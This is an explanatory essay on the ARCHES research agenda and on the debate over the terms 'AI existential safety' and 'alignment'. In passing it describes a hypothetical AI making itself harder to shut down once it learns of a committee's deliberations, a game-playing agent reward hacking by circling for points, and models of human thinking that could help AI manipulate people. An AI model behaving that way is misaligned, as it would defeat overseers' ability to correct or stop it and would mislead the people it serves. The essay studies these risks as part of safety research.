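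The single/single directions include many familiar topics besides transparency, such as calibrated confidence reports (when an AI system is 90% confident, it should be right about 90% of the time), formal proofs that a system meets its specification, and corrigibility, which means that a system cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Several single/multi directions concern hierarchies of AI systems that report to people, much as managers report to a chief executive. Another, "purpose inheritance", is about ensuring that any systems an AI creates will serve the same purpose as the original.

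ARCHES describes problems in single/multi control but proposes no research directions, leaving readers to find projects that would address them. A safe way to shut down one AI system may be dangerous when applied to a thousand at once, just as a hospital can manage if one doctor takes a sick day but not if all of them do. Shutting down only some of the systems can also be dangerous, just as a pilot can normally take off safely but not when every air traffic controller is on strike.

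Some of the multi/single directions conflict. Direction 21 would let a committee discuss an AI system in private, since members might hesitate to propose a shutdown if the system could find out and make itself harder to turn off. Direction 22 would have the system predict how the committee would deliberate, to fill in details missing from the committee's instructions. Critch and Krueger recognised the conflict and suggested that reconciling the two directions might itself be an important problem. Direction 25 would divide control over an AI system among several parties. In the simplest version, a program runs only after several people enter their passwords.

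In multi/multi delegation, direction 26 is to identify the resources a group needs to develop prepotent AI, meaning AI that would transform the Earth in ways nobody could stop. Regulators could then decide which developers to inspect, just as some American farming rules apply only above a certain level of production or land area. Direction 27 is to teach AI systems to respect a society's unwritten rules, and direction 28 is to stop people from modifying AI systems in dangerous ways.

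A reader's overview, *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, notes that the research directions become less concrete as more people and systems are involved, moving from computer science towards general questions about how groups make decisions. It attributes this to almost all earlier AI safety work having been on single/single delegation.

### Preference learning

Direction 6, preference learning, is research on how an AI system can learn to behave as a person would prefer. A chief executive who asks an employee to increase profits assumes that he won't hack a competitor's bank account, but she could never list everything she doesn't want him to do. An AI system has to fill in such gaps without departing too far from what it was told. A factory system that takes "make as many paperclips as possible" too literally could cause a catastrophe, but if it makes no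 paperclips, its owners will replace it. Critch and Krueger thought this research would mainly help with unrecognised misalignment, where developers wrongly believe that humanity would survive their system.

Writing down an objective directly can lead to the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues warned about. For example, an AI system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. In preference learning, the system treats the person's preferences as a hidden fact about the world and estimates them from what the person does. If $\theta$ stands for a possible set of preferences and $a$ for an observed action, the system can update its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

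$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The difficult term is $P(a \mid \theta)$, the chance that someone with those preferences would act that way, because it also depends on what the person knows and is able to do. Critch and Krueger gave the example of a law student who fails an exam. If she has an excellent memory and reads quickly, she may not have cared about passing, but if she has a poor memory, she may have tried hard.

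Suppose half of all students care about passing. A gifted student passes 95% of the time if she cares and 50% of the time if she doesn't. If she fails, the chance she didn't care is $0.50/(0.50+0.05)$, or about 91%. A weaker student passes 40% of the time if he cares and 20% if he doesn't. If he fails, the chance he didn't care is $0.80/(0.80+0.60)$, or about 57%. An AI system that assumed all students were gifted would often mistake inability for indifference. For this reason, Critch and Krueger included separate research directions on the limits of human reasoning (5), human beliefs (7) and models of human thinking (8), all of which would support preference learning.

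Much of this research already existed in 2020. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and an AI system both know that the system is trying to learn and carry out the person's objective. Researchers used this idea to design "pragmatic" robots, which interpret a person's actions as attempts to teach them. But Milli and Dragan found in 2019 that robots which took human behaviour literally were more robust, even when people were trying to teach. Critch and Krueger also mentioned concerns that existing methods might not capture preferences in enough detail to direct a very powerful system safely.

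Anyone who understands people's preferences precisely can also exploit them. A company could win its customers' trust by satisfying their short-term wishes, then use that trust in ways the customers would later regret. Critch and Krueger therefore wanted systems that learn people's preferences to be designed to act on those preferences too. This protects the person whose preferences the system learns, but doesn't protect others from what that person wants.

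### Human-compatible equilibria

Direction 29 is the search for economic and social roles in which nobody has much incentive to replace a human with a machine. Critch and Krueger told the story of Alice, a business owner who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in search rankings, so she pays one to handle her blog's layout. When she still falls behind, she lets the firm choose her headlines, and eventually it writes everything. Alice decided on each step herself, but she has lost her role as a writer.

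If the same happened throughout an economy, it could lead to the displacement and enfeeblement that Critch and Krueger feared. Humans may be slower than AI systems and make worse decisions. Others may also trust a computer more because it can produce a record of its internal processes, which a human can't do. A game that rewards only players who prove they are human would keep humans in their role, but Critch and Krueger wanted to know whether any less trivial game would.

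They began with "program equilibrium", a concept Moshe Tennenholtz developed in 2004. Two players each submit a computer program, and the programs play a game against each other. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player would want to replace her own after seeing the other's. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no player wants to change strategy, whereas here no player wants to replace the agent itself, which is what happened to Alice.

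Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate where ordinary players would not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose two programs follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that my opponent will cooperate with me, and otherwise defect". If each tried to simulate the other, it would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever. In 2019, Critch showed that proofs can avoid this problem. In outline:

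1. Let $C$ be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let $\Box C$ mean that $C$ has a proof.
2. If $C$ had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make $C$ true. The programs can work this out from their own code, so they can prove $\Box C \rightarrow C$.
3. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove $\Box C \rightarrow C$ can also prove $C$.
4. Both programs therefore find a proof of $C$, and both cooperate.

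Critch's version extends Löb's theorem to programs with limited resources. The outcome is stable because if one player switched to a program that always defects, the other program would find no proof of cooperation and would defect too.

Humans have no source code to show, so Critch and Krueger proposed using a program to stand in for them. A human-compatible equilibrium would consist of a human $H$, an AI system $Q$ and a program $P$ that models the human. $P$ and $Q$ must be in program equilibrium, and $P$'s play against $Q$ must predict very well how $H$ would play. They suggested starting with models from cognitive science. AI systems might later use such models to judge whether the people around them were likely to cooperate, so that a machine economy would not exclude humans just because nobody could prove they were trustworthy.

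The proposal addresses only the problem of trust. If an AI system can do Alice's work faster and better, her clients may replace her however well they can predict her behaviour. The model would also have to be very accurate, and Critch and Krueger warned elsewhere in the report that detailed models of human thinking could help AI systems manipulate people. Their main concern about direction 29 itself was that the same theory could help AI systems interact very stably with each other but badly with humans.

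### Existential safety systems

Critch and Krueger set out four objectives for AI that many people govern together, placing them between the research directions for one stakeholder and those for several. The objectives are to make joint oversight easier, reduce races by letting rivals share control, limit risks that only one party thinks are worth taking, and help people build "existential safety systems".

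An existential safety system is a somewhat autonomous organisation of people, automated tools or both, whose main purpose is to protect the public from threats on the scale of extinction. It might watch for places where people are gaining the ability to make a destructive technology, forecast dangerous inventions, predict catastrophic conflicts, or order powerful AI systems to shut down. Critch and Krueger thought some government agencies might already qualify. Such a system doesn't strictly need AI, but AI could help it process large amounts of data or run simulations.

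These examples differ greatly in how much power they give the system. A system that only warns the authorities leaves the decision to people, whereas one that can shut down other AI systems has power over everyone who depends on them. People might also find it hard to stop a safety system that could overrule every other system, and it could become the kind of danger it was meant to prevent. Critch and Krueger acknowledged that someone could misuse such systems, deliberately or by accident. They expected countries to demand a say in running them, and thought the systems might not be built if the countries couldn't agree.

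Sharing control might also make decisions more cautious. Critch gave the example of a committee in which one member would accept a risk to society for anti-ageing research and another would accept one for space travel. Neither wants to take the other's risk or see humanity die out, so they may decide to wait. The outcome depends on the committee's rules, since the two could also agree to support each other's gambles. Critch and Krueger recognised that collaboration can go wrong, for instance through groupthink, collusion or everyone leaving a shared problem to someone else.

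### Why each direction carries a warning

Critch and Krueger discussed the possible harms of every research direction. They were responding partly to a 2018 article in which Brent Hecht and colleagues argued that computing researchers described only the benefits of their work, as if doctors wrote about treatments without mentioning side effects. Hecht and colleagues called on peer reviewers to require authors to also consider negative effects. By 2020, according to Critch, the machine learning conference NeurIPS required statements about such effects.

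*Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* notes that the most common warning is about false security, which can arise when AI systems start to interact or become more powerful. Other warnings are more specific. If researchers publish all their safety tests, developers can design systems that pass them without being safe, so Critch and Krueger recommended keeping some unpublished. If regulators publish a limit on computing power, many developers may operate just below it. Techniques that stop criminals from modifying an AI system could also stop its owners from repairing it. Critch and Krueger's mildest warning was about corrigibility, where they saw few harms beyond the usual risk of trusting it too far.

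Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 that AI systems able to read and use everything on the internet would no longer face one of the main barriers to prepotence. The barrier was that human society's accumulated knowledge was not yet available to machines in usable form. Language models have since learned from vast amounts of online text, so this barrier is now much lower.

Even successful research directions can do harm if people use the results too early. Suppose researchers make a breakthrough in single/single delegation, and several companies use it to release AI systems for different customers. The breakthrough may help researchers who study multi/multi delegation, but the products will start interacting before that research is finished. Critch and Krueger therefore distinguished a discovery's effects on later research from the effects of deploying it.

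ARCHES calls its method for assessing research highly rudimentary. The method identifies possible harms without estimating how likely they are or whether the benefits outweigh them. For direction 5, on the limits of reasoning, ARCHES says it is unclear whether progress would raise or lower the risk overall. A researcher cannot use these assessments to decide whether to start a project. Critch didn't want the warnings to discourage people, though. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had met researchers who became unproductive because they were afraid of accidentally destroying the world, and he encouraged them to continue their work while staying alert to the risks.

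### Five earlier agendas

Critch and Krueger compared their report with five technical agendas published between 2014 and 2018 and found no direct discussion of existential risk in any of them. Some agendas included related concerns. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, wrote that powerful AI could have an enormous impact on humanity and cause catastrophic damage. But Critch said that people could read their agenda or the paper by Amodei and colleagues without thinking about extinction.

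Four of the five agendas also did not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders: Soares and Fallenstein's, Amodei and colleagues' on accidents, Leike and colleagues' on learning a reward function from human feedback, and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Jessica Taylor and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues asked how to keep increasingly autonomous systems aligned with their operators' interests, which is close to the single/single part of ARCHES. The fifth agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell and colleagues, covers some questions about multiple stakeholders in its section on law and ethics. It also considers the risk of losing control of AI, though it gives more attention to AI's benefits than ARCHES does.

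Critch and Krueger also looked beyond accidents, to people who deliberately deploy destructive AI and to social conditions that encourage recklessness. But they said they did not directly address how users could come to trust that an AI system is aligned, a question Leike and colleagues had discussed in an earlier agenda.

An agenda about aligning AI with a single user would have left out all nine directions that involve several people (21 to 29), but it could have kept much of the single/multi research. For example, purpose inheritance builds on Fallenstein and Soares's work on how an AI system can reason about its successors, and the direction on hierarchies of AI systems addresses the scalable oversight problem described by Amodei and colleagues.

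If "alignment" can also mean alignment with a group, then modelling a committee (22), helping its members resolve disagreements (23 and 24) and learning a social contract (27) would fit. Five directions are still hard to describe as alignment research: private discussions for overseers, shared control, criteria for inspecting developers, protection against modification, and human-compatible equilibria. They concern who can watch, change, share or replace an AI system, and these questions remain even if the system does exactly what its user wants. Alice's blogging firm raised such questions although it did everything she asked, and a thief could retrain a perfectly aligned system to serve someone else.

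## Why Critch wanted a term separate from "safety" and "alignment"

Critch and Krueger wrote little in ARCHES about their choice of terms. Critch made the case for a separate term later in 2020, first in his Future of Life Institute interview in September and then in November in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. About half his motivation for the post was a worry that progress on alignment would not be enough for human survival. That claim is disputed, but most of his points about terminology don't depend on it.

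### "Safety" as a euphemism

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said that once "AI safety" had become a respectable phrase, people worried about extinction used it as a euphemism for that concern. By 2020, some of them had come to deny that ordinary safety problems were safety problems. He had heard different people say, many times, that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", which could reasonably baffle an engineer who works on keeping cars from hitting pedestrians.

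Critch wasn't sure the euphemism had been a mistake, because the milder word had at least let people begin talking about bad outcomes. By 2020 there was less need for it. When he brought up existential risk with machine learning researchers, some objected that robots couldn't even fold laundry yet. Others said things were moving so fast that anything might happen, and a few said machines would of course replace humanity and nobody could stop it. He guessed that at least 30% now acknowledged the risk in some way, compared with roughly none six years earlier. This was a very rough impression, and he pointed out that some of them may just have been polite.

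In November, Critch gave three reasons for keeping "AI existential safety" separate from "AI safety". He expected "AI safety" to stop working as a euphemism for preventing extinction as more people took up AI safety in the ordinary sense. He thought extinction deserved a discussion that nobody would confuse with car safety. And he wanted to keep "AI safety" as a broad goal that people with different worries could share. He had made a similar point in the interview, where he warned people concerned about extinction not to get angry with colleagues who studied unfair lending. He said both groups faced the same habit of mentioning only the benefits of research.

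In later forum comments, Critch called "AI safety" one of several "euphemistic / dog-whistley terms". He wanted existential safety to be a cause that people could understand without belonging to the effective altruism movement or accepting longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. He also disliked "long-term AI safety", because it suggested that the danger was far off and could be dealt with later. Krueger has made the same complaint about dividing the field into short-term and long-term safety.

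Critch also objected to the connotations of "safety". In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that the word usually refers to acute risks, in which something bad happens at a particular place and time, as in a car crash. AI could instead destroy humanity over many years through the combined effects of many systems and organisations, and people often call the principles for preventing that kind of harm "ethics". He thought existential safety had something in common with both. Like car safety, it means always keeping a system within certain limits. A car has to stay on the road and not overheat, and humanity has to continue to exist. Like ethics, existential safety also involves getting many parties with different aims to avoid ruining things for each other.

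This argument is weak, because people also talk about the safety of asbestos, or of a drug that patients take for decades. Critch seems to have dropped it by November, when he defined AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks in general, with existential safety as an extreme special case. His complaint about the euphemism is stronger, because even if "safety" includes preventing extinction, someone who uses the word to mean only that will mislead people.

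Speaking plainly also has risks, some of which Critch and Krueger had listed in ARCHES. They feared that researchers would raise false alarms too often, that beliefs about existential safety would become tied to political ideologies, or that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction. The word "existential" makes it easier to accuse researchers of alarmism, which Amodei and colleagues had avoided by using everyday examples, such as a robot knocking over a vase.

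The vaguer term still became political. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026), Krueger wrote that the Trump administration and technology interests had conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, which was easier because early safety work on language models had concentrated on racial and gender bias. He wasn't sure how well the tactic had worked, but he thought it had led some people to rebrand their work as "AI security". A separate name might have made it harder for critics to dismiss extinction by complaining about bias, though it would not have kept the subject out of politics.

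Krueger described the original euphemism, "AI safety", as closer to a strategy. He thought people adopted it around 2015 to make concern about extinction legitimate by grouping it with problems such as car crashes. This partly worked, but it also diluted the phrase, so people popularised "existential safety" in response. Yarin Gal, who was a research director alongside Krueger at the British government's AI safety institute, described his own work as AI safety but not as existential safety. The two men evidently needed both terms to describe how their work differed. Even when speaking to other safety researchers in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) specified that companies underinvest in safety "when safety means existential safety".

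Critch was too confident in predicting that "safety" would have very little staying power as a synonym for "existential safety". By 2026, Krueger thought usage had "come full circle", with people again using "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, although the phrase also covered a larger set of concerns. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on how to define the field, reports no consensus on which research topics belong to it.

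### Four reasons against "alignment"

Some people had tried to avoid this confusion by saying "alignment" instead. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, described "alignment" as a way to separate existential risks from the ethical and security concerns that "AI safety" had come to include. The writer had seen this preference only among people from the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong, and asked whether anyone else shared it.

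Critch thought this replaced one misleading word with another, and gave four reasons. One was that the change would offend everybody. As "alignment" became more popular, people who wanted to discuss extinction would keep running into work on making products follow instructions, and people who did that work would keep hearing that the real subject was extinction. Each group would think its own topic was "obviously what we should be talking about". Critch gave no evidence for this, and many words have two meanings without causing much trouble because context makes clear which one is intended, though context helps less when both groups share the same forums and conferences.

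He also argued that alignment was a cluster of well-defined technical problems, important for many reasons, and deserved a name that didn't secretly mean preventing extinction. In the interview, he had cited the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict which films subscribers would like, as an alignment problem that people can work on without thinking about extinction. Alignment is less well defined than he suggested, since his own definition left open whether a system must succeed in doing what someone wants or only try. But engineers need a word for this kind of work under either version.

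Critch claimed that existential safety was also technically well-definable and deserved a name that didn't secretly mean doing what the user asks. How well it can be defined depends on which of his two definitions one uses.

Finally, he thought that using one word for both alignment and existential safety would hide risks. Alignment research doesn't automatically help humanity survive, and it might create new dangers if society doesn't steer how people use the results. If "alignment" means keeping humanity safe, the reasonable question "Could this alignment method endanger humanity?" sounds like a contradiction.

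This last reason is the most convincing, and it doesn't require Critch to be right about the dangers. Even someone who believes that aligned AI would be enough for humanity to survive needs two terms to state that belief, because with only one it would be true by definition and nobody could test it. Christiano, for example, disputed several of Critch's judgements in comments on the post, but strongly agreed that there should be separate terms and generally liked the definitions. His only regret was that "AI existential safety forum" would be a bit of a mouthful, and the Alignment Forum kept its name.

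The 2022 essay *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* prefers "alignment" to "safety" because "safety" leads people to think that a harmless but useless machine would count as success. The objection also applies to "existential safety", which names only something to avoid. That is less of a problem for Critch, who wanted a name only for preventing one kind of outcome. The essay also admits that "alignment" was slipping on the "semantic treadmill" and might soon need replacing.

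### Whether "existential" is clear

In September 2020, Critch used "existential safety" only for preventing extinction, as ARCHES does. He told the Future of Life Institute that computer scientists had "a lot of allergy" to anything vague, so he had tried to pick the most clearly definable outcome, whether humans are there or not. He also cared about preventing other very large dangers, such as a totalitarian regime that lasts forever or great numbers of sentient AI systems that suffer, and suggested the term "societal-scale risk" for them. With a separate term, people could work together without first agreeing on whether such futures were worse than extinction.

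The word "existential" confused even Critch's interviewer, Lucas Perry. Perry summed up existential safety as including ethics, values and the building of a thriving civilisation that is "existentially preferable" to others. Critch agreed with everything except "existentially preferable", explaining that he meant only preserving existence. Perry recited Bostrom's definition a few minutes later, and his knowledge of the subject may have misled him where a newcomer, relying on the everyday meaning of "existence", might have understood Critch better.

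In his November post, Critch broadened the definition of AI existential safety to preventing AI technology from posing risks to humanity that are at least comparable to extinction in their moral significance. He called this a bit more general than the definition in ARCHES and believed it was fairly consistent with Bostrom's usage. Under the new definition, a permanent totalitarian regime counts if it is about as bad as extinction. People have to argue about whether it is, and Critch had wanted to spare computer scientists that argument in September.

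The change also weakens his claim that existential safety is technically well-definable. A researcher can define human survival without judging how bad a dictatorship would be, but "comparable moral significance" requires that judgement. Critch expected the new definition to last because it directly addresses what the term has to do with existence, but the definition in ARCHES does this at least as well.

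His exchange with Christiano suggests a better explanation. Christiano wrote that without a definition he would have taken the term to mean reducing the existential risk posed by AI, and asked whether Critch was trying to distinguish it from Bostrom's concept. Critch said that Christiano's reading was fine, but that if he could rewrite Bostrom's terminology, he would keep "existential risk" for risks to the existence of humanity and call other equally serious risks "existential-level risks". He thought it might be too late to change, because Bostrom's meaning was already on Wikipedia. Critch therefore seems to have adopted the broader definition to fit how readers used the word, while still thinking the narrower meaning was clearer.

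Some people stretched the term further. In a comment on the forum discussion *Don't call it AI alignment*, Rob Bensinger called "AGI existential safety" the most popular relatively unambiguous term for "making the AGI transition go well". But that transition could go badly in many ways far less serious than extinction, such as by causing a long depression. "Existential" indicates roughly how large a disaster the speaker means, which "safety" alone does not, but listeners may still have to ask whose definition the speaker is using. The later coinage "AI notkilleveryoneism" avoids this ambiguity, though it is hard to use seriously.

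### Whether a clearer name changes anyone's work

Within weeks, one listener responded to the interview in an October 2020 essay, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*. The writer admitted to having blurred safety and existential safety, and described how hard it was to explain an interest in existential risk even to people in machine learning. The writer had also assumed, without examining it, that solving the alignment problem would prevent an AI catastrophe. Critch's separation of the terms made it possible to question that assumption. The writer had never seen the issue raised on the Alignment Forum and suspected that many others had assumed the same, but allowed that they might want to solve the case of one person and one AI system first.

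This is a good example of a distinction between words helping someone notice a question. But it is only one person's account, and that person heard Critch's arguments at the same time as his vocabulary. Critch had compared AI to pollution, where each driver benefits from driving and everyone shares the damage, and that comparison alone might have been enough to prompt the question. The essay records a change of belief, but not a change of research project.

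A clearer term would let people rate the same work differently for different purposes, which could affect the projects they choose. In the interview, Critch discussed a car trained to drive in dry weather that encounters rain for the first time. Research on robustness might help it handle the rain, or at least detect that something is wrong and pull over. This is safety research, yet Critch rated work on robustness to unfamiliar conditions only 1 out of 10 for its helpfulness to existential safety. He thought companies such as Uber and Google would do the work anyway, because they can't sell products that fail whenever conditions change. Without a separate term, a student who wanted to prevent extinction might choose the topic just because people call it safety.

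Christiano accepted the definitions but questioned the rating. Researchers can only test an AI system's behaviour before they deploy it, so they need to know that it will behave the same way afterwards. He pointed out that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that anyone would have recognised as a problem if it had appeared during training. For them, robustness research is nearly central to existential safety. Shared terms helped Critch and Christiano see where they disagreed, but the two still didn't agree on what to work on.

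Names can also affect research through funding. *What Is AI Safety?* notes that AI safety has become a funding area for grantmakers and that its leaders have growing influence with policymakers. Once a funder sets money aside for a named field, the definition of that field affects who can apply. This gives researchers a reason to start new projects, but also to relabel their old ones.

### What became of "alignment"

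In November 2020, Critch predicted that "alignment" would probably keep much the same meaning as it became more popular, with an AI system trying to do, or succeeding in doing, what a person or institution wants. He thought the looser sense, in which AI technology as a whole fits human values, had little future in technical discussions outside "a relatively cloistered community". He suggested calling that broader goal "humanitarian AI governance", or perhaps "civilizational alignment".

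Krueger's PhD thesis, which he quotes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, shows that the usage Critch opposed was still common in 2021. He wrote in the thesis that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the most popular term for technical work on reducing existential risk, and was more specific to existential safety. By 2026 he had become much more critical of the term "alignment", calling it "dangerous" in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*.

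Krueger attributed the change in meaning to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Its developers had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, so it didn't follow instructions. But if someone typed a list of English fruit names with their French translations and left the last translation blank, GPT-3 would probably fill it in. It could already translate, and developers only had to train it to do so when asked. They did this with alignment techniques, which made the model a usable product. AI researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want.

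Krueger considers this a different meaning from the original one. He uses "alignment" only for what an AI system wants, so a model that fails because it doesn't know how to do something is not misaligned. Critch's definition already included success, so by his standard the meaning has hardly changed. The co-authors also give different origins for the word. Critch traced it to Shapiro and Shachter's 2002 paper, whereas Krueger wrote that people invented it for the hard technical problem of existential safety. Both could be right if the word arose twice.

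More recent usage mostly supports Critch's prediction. In *What is AI alignment?*, written for a course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, Jones (2024) defined alignment as making AI systems try to do what their creators intend. One of his examples of misalignment is an image generator that exacerbates stereotypes. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, by several measures including "spec compliance", which is how well a model follows a written specification of its behaviour. A company can check spec compliance without asking whether humanity will survive. If the specification tells a model to refuse dangerous requests, refusing one counts as aligned even though the user wanted the model to comply. Barak was giving his own intuitions, not an official definition, but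 his usage fits Critch's description of an institution getting what it wants.

Some people are disappointed by the narrow meaning of "alignment". *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, complained that alignment researchers were solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for" rather than the problem of preventing extinction. Critch had made much the same point in 2020, though not as a complaint, when he told the Future of Life Institute that alignment research was taking off because AI had become very profitable for anyone who could get it to do what customers wanted.

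The broader meaning of "alignment" is still in use, though. *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a researcher who left his job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work to keep AI systems within human control. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. In this usage, the state of alignment is a guide to whether people will survive. Critch had expected this sense to last among people already concerned about extinction, so the article doesn't refute him, but its readers have to deal with both meanings.

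Krueger thinks this mixture gives people false reassurance. When a company calls its model aligned, it may only mean that the model seems to behave as intended, while some listeners hear a claim about the fate of humanity. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he described several such confusions, all of which he said make the situation seem better than it is. Developers may not be able to tell whether a model is aligned, which he called the assurance problem and thought might be harder than alignment itself. No model is perfectly aligned, and nobody knows how close to perfect is close enough. A method that makes a translation app follow instructions may not work for an autonomous agent, or for a superintelligence designed by another AI. In 2020, Critch had mainly expected the double meaning to annoy people and to hide risks from researchers, but by 2026 it could also mislead anyone who read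 a company's announcement.

Krueger was less worried about "safety", and thought its confusing uses had not done too much damage to the discussion. He still prefers "AI existential safety" for his own work. On his Future of Life Institute profile, he says his primary goal is to increase AI existential safety and that technical research is unlikely to play a decisive part in this. "Alignment" would be a poor name for that goal even if everyone agreed on its meaning, because he thinks the main challenge is getting the world to coordinate.

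## The dispute over whether aligned AI would be enough for human survival

Critch cared about the separate term mainly because he believed that AI systems could each do what their users wanted and still destroy humanity together. If he is right, much of the danger could remain even after researchers solve alignment. Christiano and several other researchers disputed this, and the argument has continued in new forms since 2020.

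### Externalities

An externality is a harm that falls mostly on people other than whoever causes it. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Critch extended his comparison with drivers' pollution to countries. A country that switches from fossil fuels to clean energy pays for the switch and may fall behind economically, while the whole world shares the benefit. Critch thought AI was most likely to cause extinction through externalities, produced by systems that had different designers and owners and that nobody had designed to interact well.

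Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies each have an AI system perfectly aligned with its owner. Each company can do something that earns it 10 but causes 20 of harm, spread evenly over all 100, so its own share of that harm is only 0.2. If $j$ other companies go ahead, its options are worth:

$$\text{go ahead: } 10 - 0.2(j+1) \qquad\qquad \text{hold back: } -0.2j$$

Each company is better off by 9.8 if it goes ahead, whatever the others do, so an aligned system that considers only this choice would recommend going ahead. But if all 100 companies do so, each earns 10 and suffers 20, leaving it 10 worse off than if none had. Making the systems obey their owners more closely would not change this outcome.

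The companies could escape by agreeing to hold back. Any group of more than 50 would gain from such an agreement, even if the rest carried on, because each member would give up 10 and avoid more than 10 of harm. But each member could still gain 9.8 by cheating, so the group would have to detect cheats and fine them at least that much. The problem also shrinks when there are fewer companies. If there were only two, each would suffer half the harm it caused and so gain nothing by going ahead.

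Critch expected the worst failures to be nobody's fault. He compared them to a patient getting a huge medical bill because nobody obtained the insurer's authorisation. The patient or doctor could have caught the problem, and an administrator should have dealt with it, but none of them wanted this to happen. In his November 2020 post, Critch added that harm is easier to punish through the legal system when one party is responsible. A company might therefore make its product safe enough to sell legally while nobody dealt with the harm it caused by interacting with other companies' products.

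Pollution is a good example of an externality, but it has not come close to wiping out humanity. To argue that externalities could lead to extinction, Critch relied on the human fragility argument in ARCHES, that an economy of machines could keep running while it ruined the air or water people need. The externality argument explains why people might not stop this, but not how likely the machines are to do it.

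### Ten research areas

Critch drew practical conclusions from this argument by rating ten existing areas of AI research on scales out of 10. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and did not defer to other researchers in setting them. "Helpfulness" is how much further work would help existential safety, allowing for possible harmful uses. "Educational value" is how much someone worried about extinction would learn from the area, and "neglect" is how far its technical progress fell short of what Critch thought was needed.

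| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness (coping with unfamiliar conditions) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training AI systems that interact) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
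| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability (making an AI system's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Critch rated preference learning low because he thought companies would mostly use it to model consumers just well enough to sell them products or get them to click on ads. He also thought most alignment research was unhelpful, because companies would pay for it anyway and progress would let them release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties.

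Either of these objections could apply to alignment research, but both are unlikely to apply strongly to the same project. If companies will do the research anyway, an extra researcher adds little, but also does little to bring releases forward.

Critch was partly generalising from his own experience. In 2011, he concluded that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research, but AI researchers told him it was too soon to think about that. By 2020, he similarly expected alignment to take off and create a need for what he called "AI civility", and he thought many alignment researchers considered this premature.

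He rated interpretability highly because developers who understand their systems are less likely to misjudge them, and because rival countries could sign treaties more easily if they could see what each other's systems were doing. On accountability, he contrasted technology companies with pharmaceutical companies, which need certification to develop synthetic viruses and must accept outside audits. In 2020, hardly any public rules limited what a technology company could develop in its own laboratory.

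Critch considered computational social choice important because he forecast an "alignment revolution", in which companies would sell well-aligned AI widely and the economy would become too fast and complicated for people to follow. Other algorithms would then have to keep the economy accountable to human wellbeing. Critch thought it would be a terrible idea to let future AI systems work out the principles for doing so, because people would be less able to check whether the answers were reasonable.

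Research on groups didn't always score well. Multi-agent reinforcement learning got only 2, because companies would probably use it to deploy fleets of machines quickly. Even research on helping these machines cooperate could backfire if their cooperation excluded humans.

Critch also calculated how reliable AI would have to be if people used it on a large scale. He imagined a million operations, such as a person delegating a task to an AI system or one AI system upgrading another. To be 55% sure that none of them causes a catastrophe, the average probability $p$ that each one is safe has to satisfy:

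$$p^{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.55 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.55^{1/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9999994$$

Critch put the required success rate at 99.99994%, which allows about one catastrophe in 1.7 million operations. This would be hard to establish by testing. An operation that failed 0.3% of the time, about 5,000 times the allowed rate, would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 1,000 times in a row.

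The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that each operation carries an independent risk of disaster. If all the operations depended on the same design, there might be a 55% chance that every one was safe and a 45% chance that the design had a fatal flaw. The calculation also does not establish that a typical operation could cause extinction. Still, a small risk becomes a large one if people take it often enough, which is a reason to want very reliable AI. Critch described extending safety from the first 1,000 operations to a million as a problem of robustness, one of the two areas he had rated lowest.

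### Governance demands

Critch thought computer scientists could do most for existential safety by preparing for "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid particular effects on society. People might demand that AI be fair, or that it not cause human extinction. Governments are reluctant to require something that companies can plausibly call impossible. Companies can keep making that claim for a long time if the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away, but it becomes harder once researchers have published a solution. Critch wanted researchers to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start on solutions, without exaggerating how complete they were.

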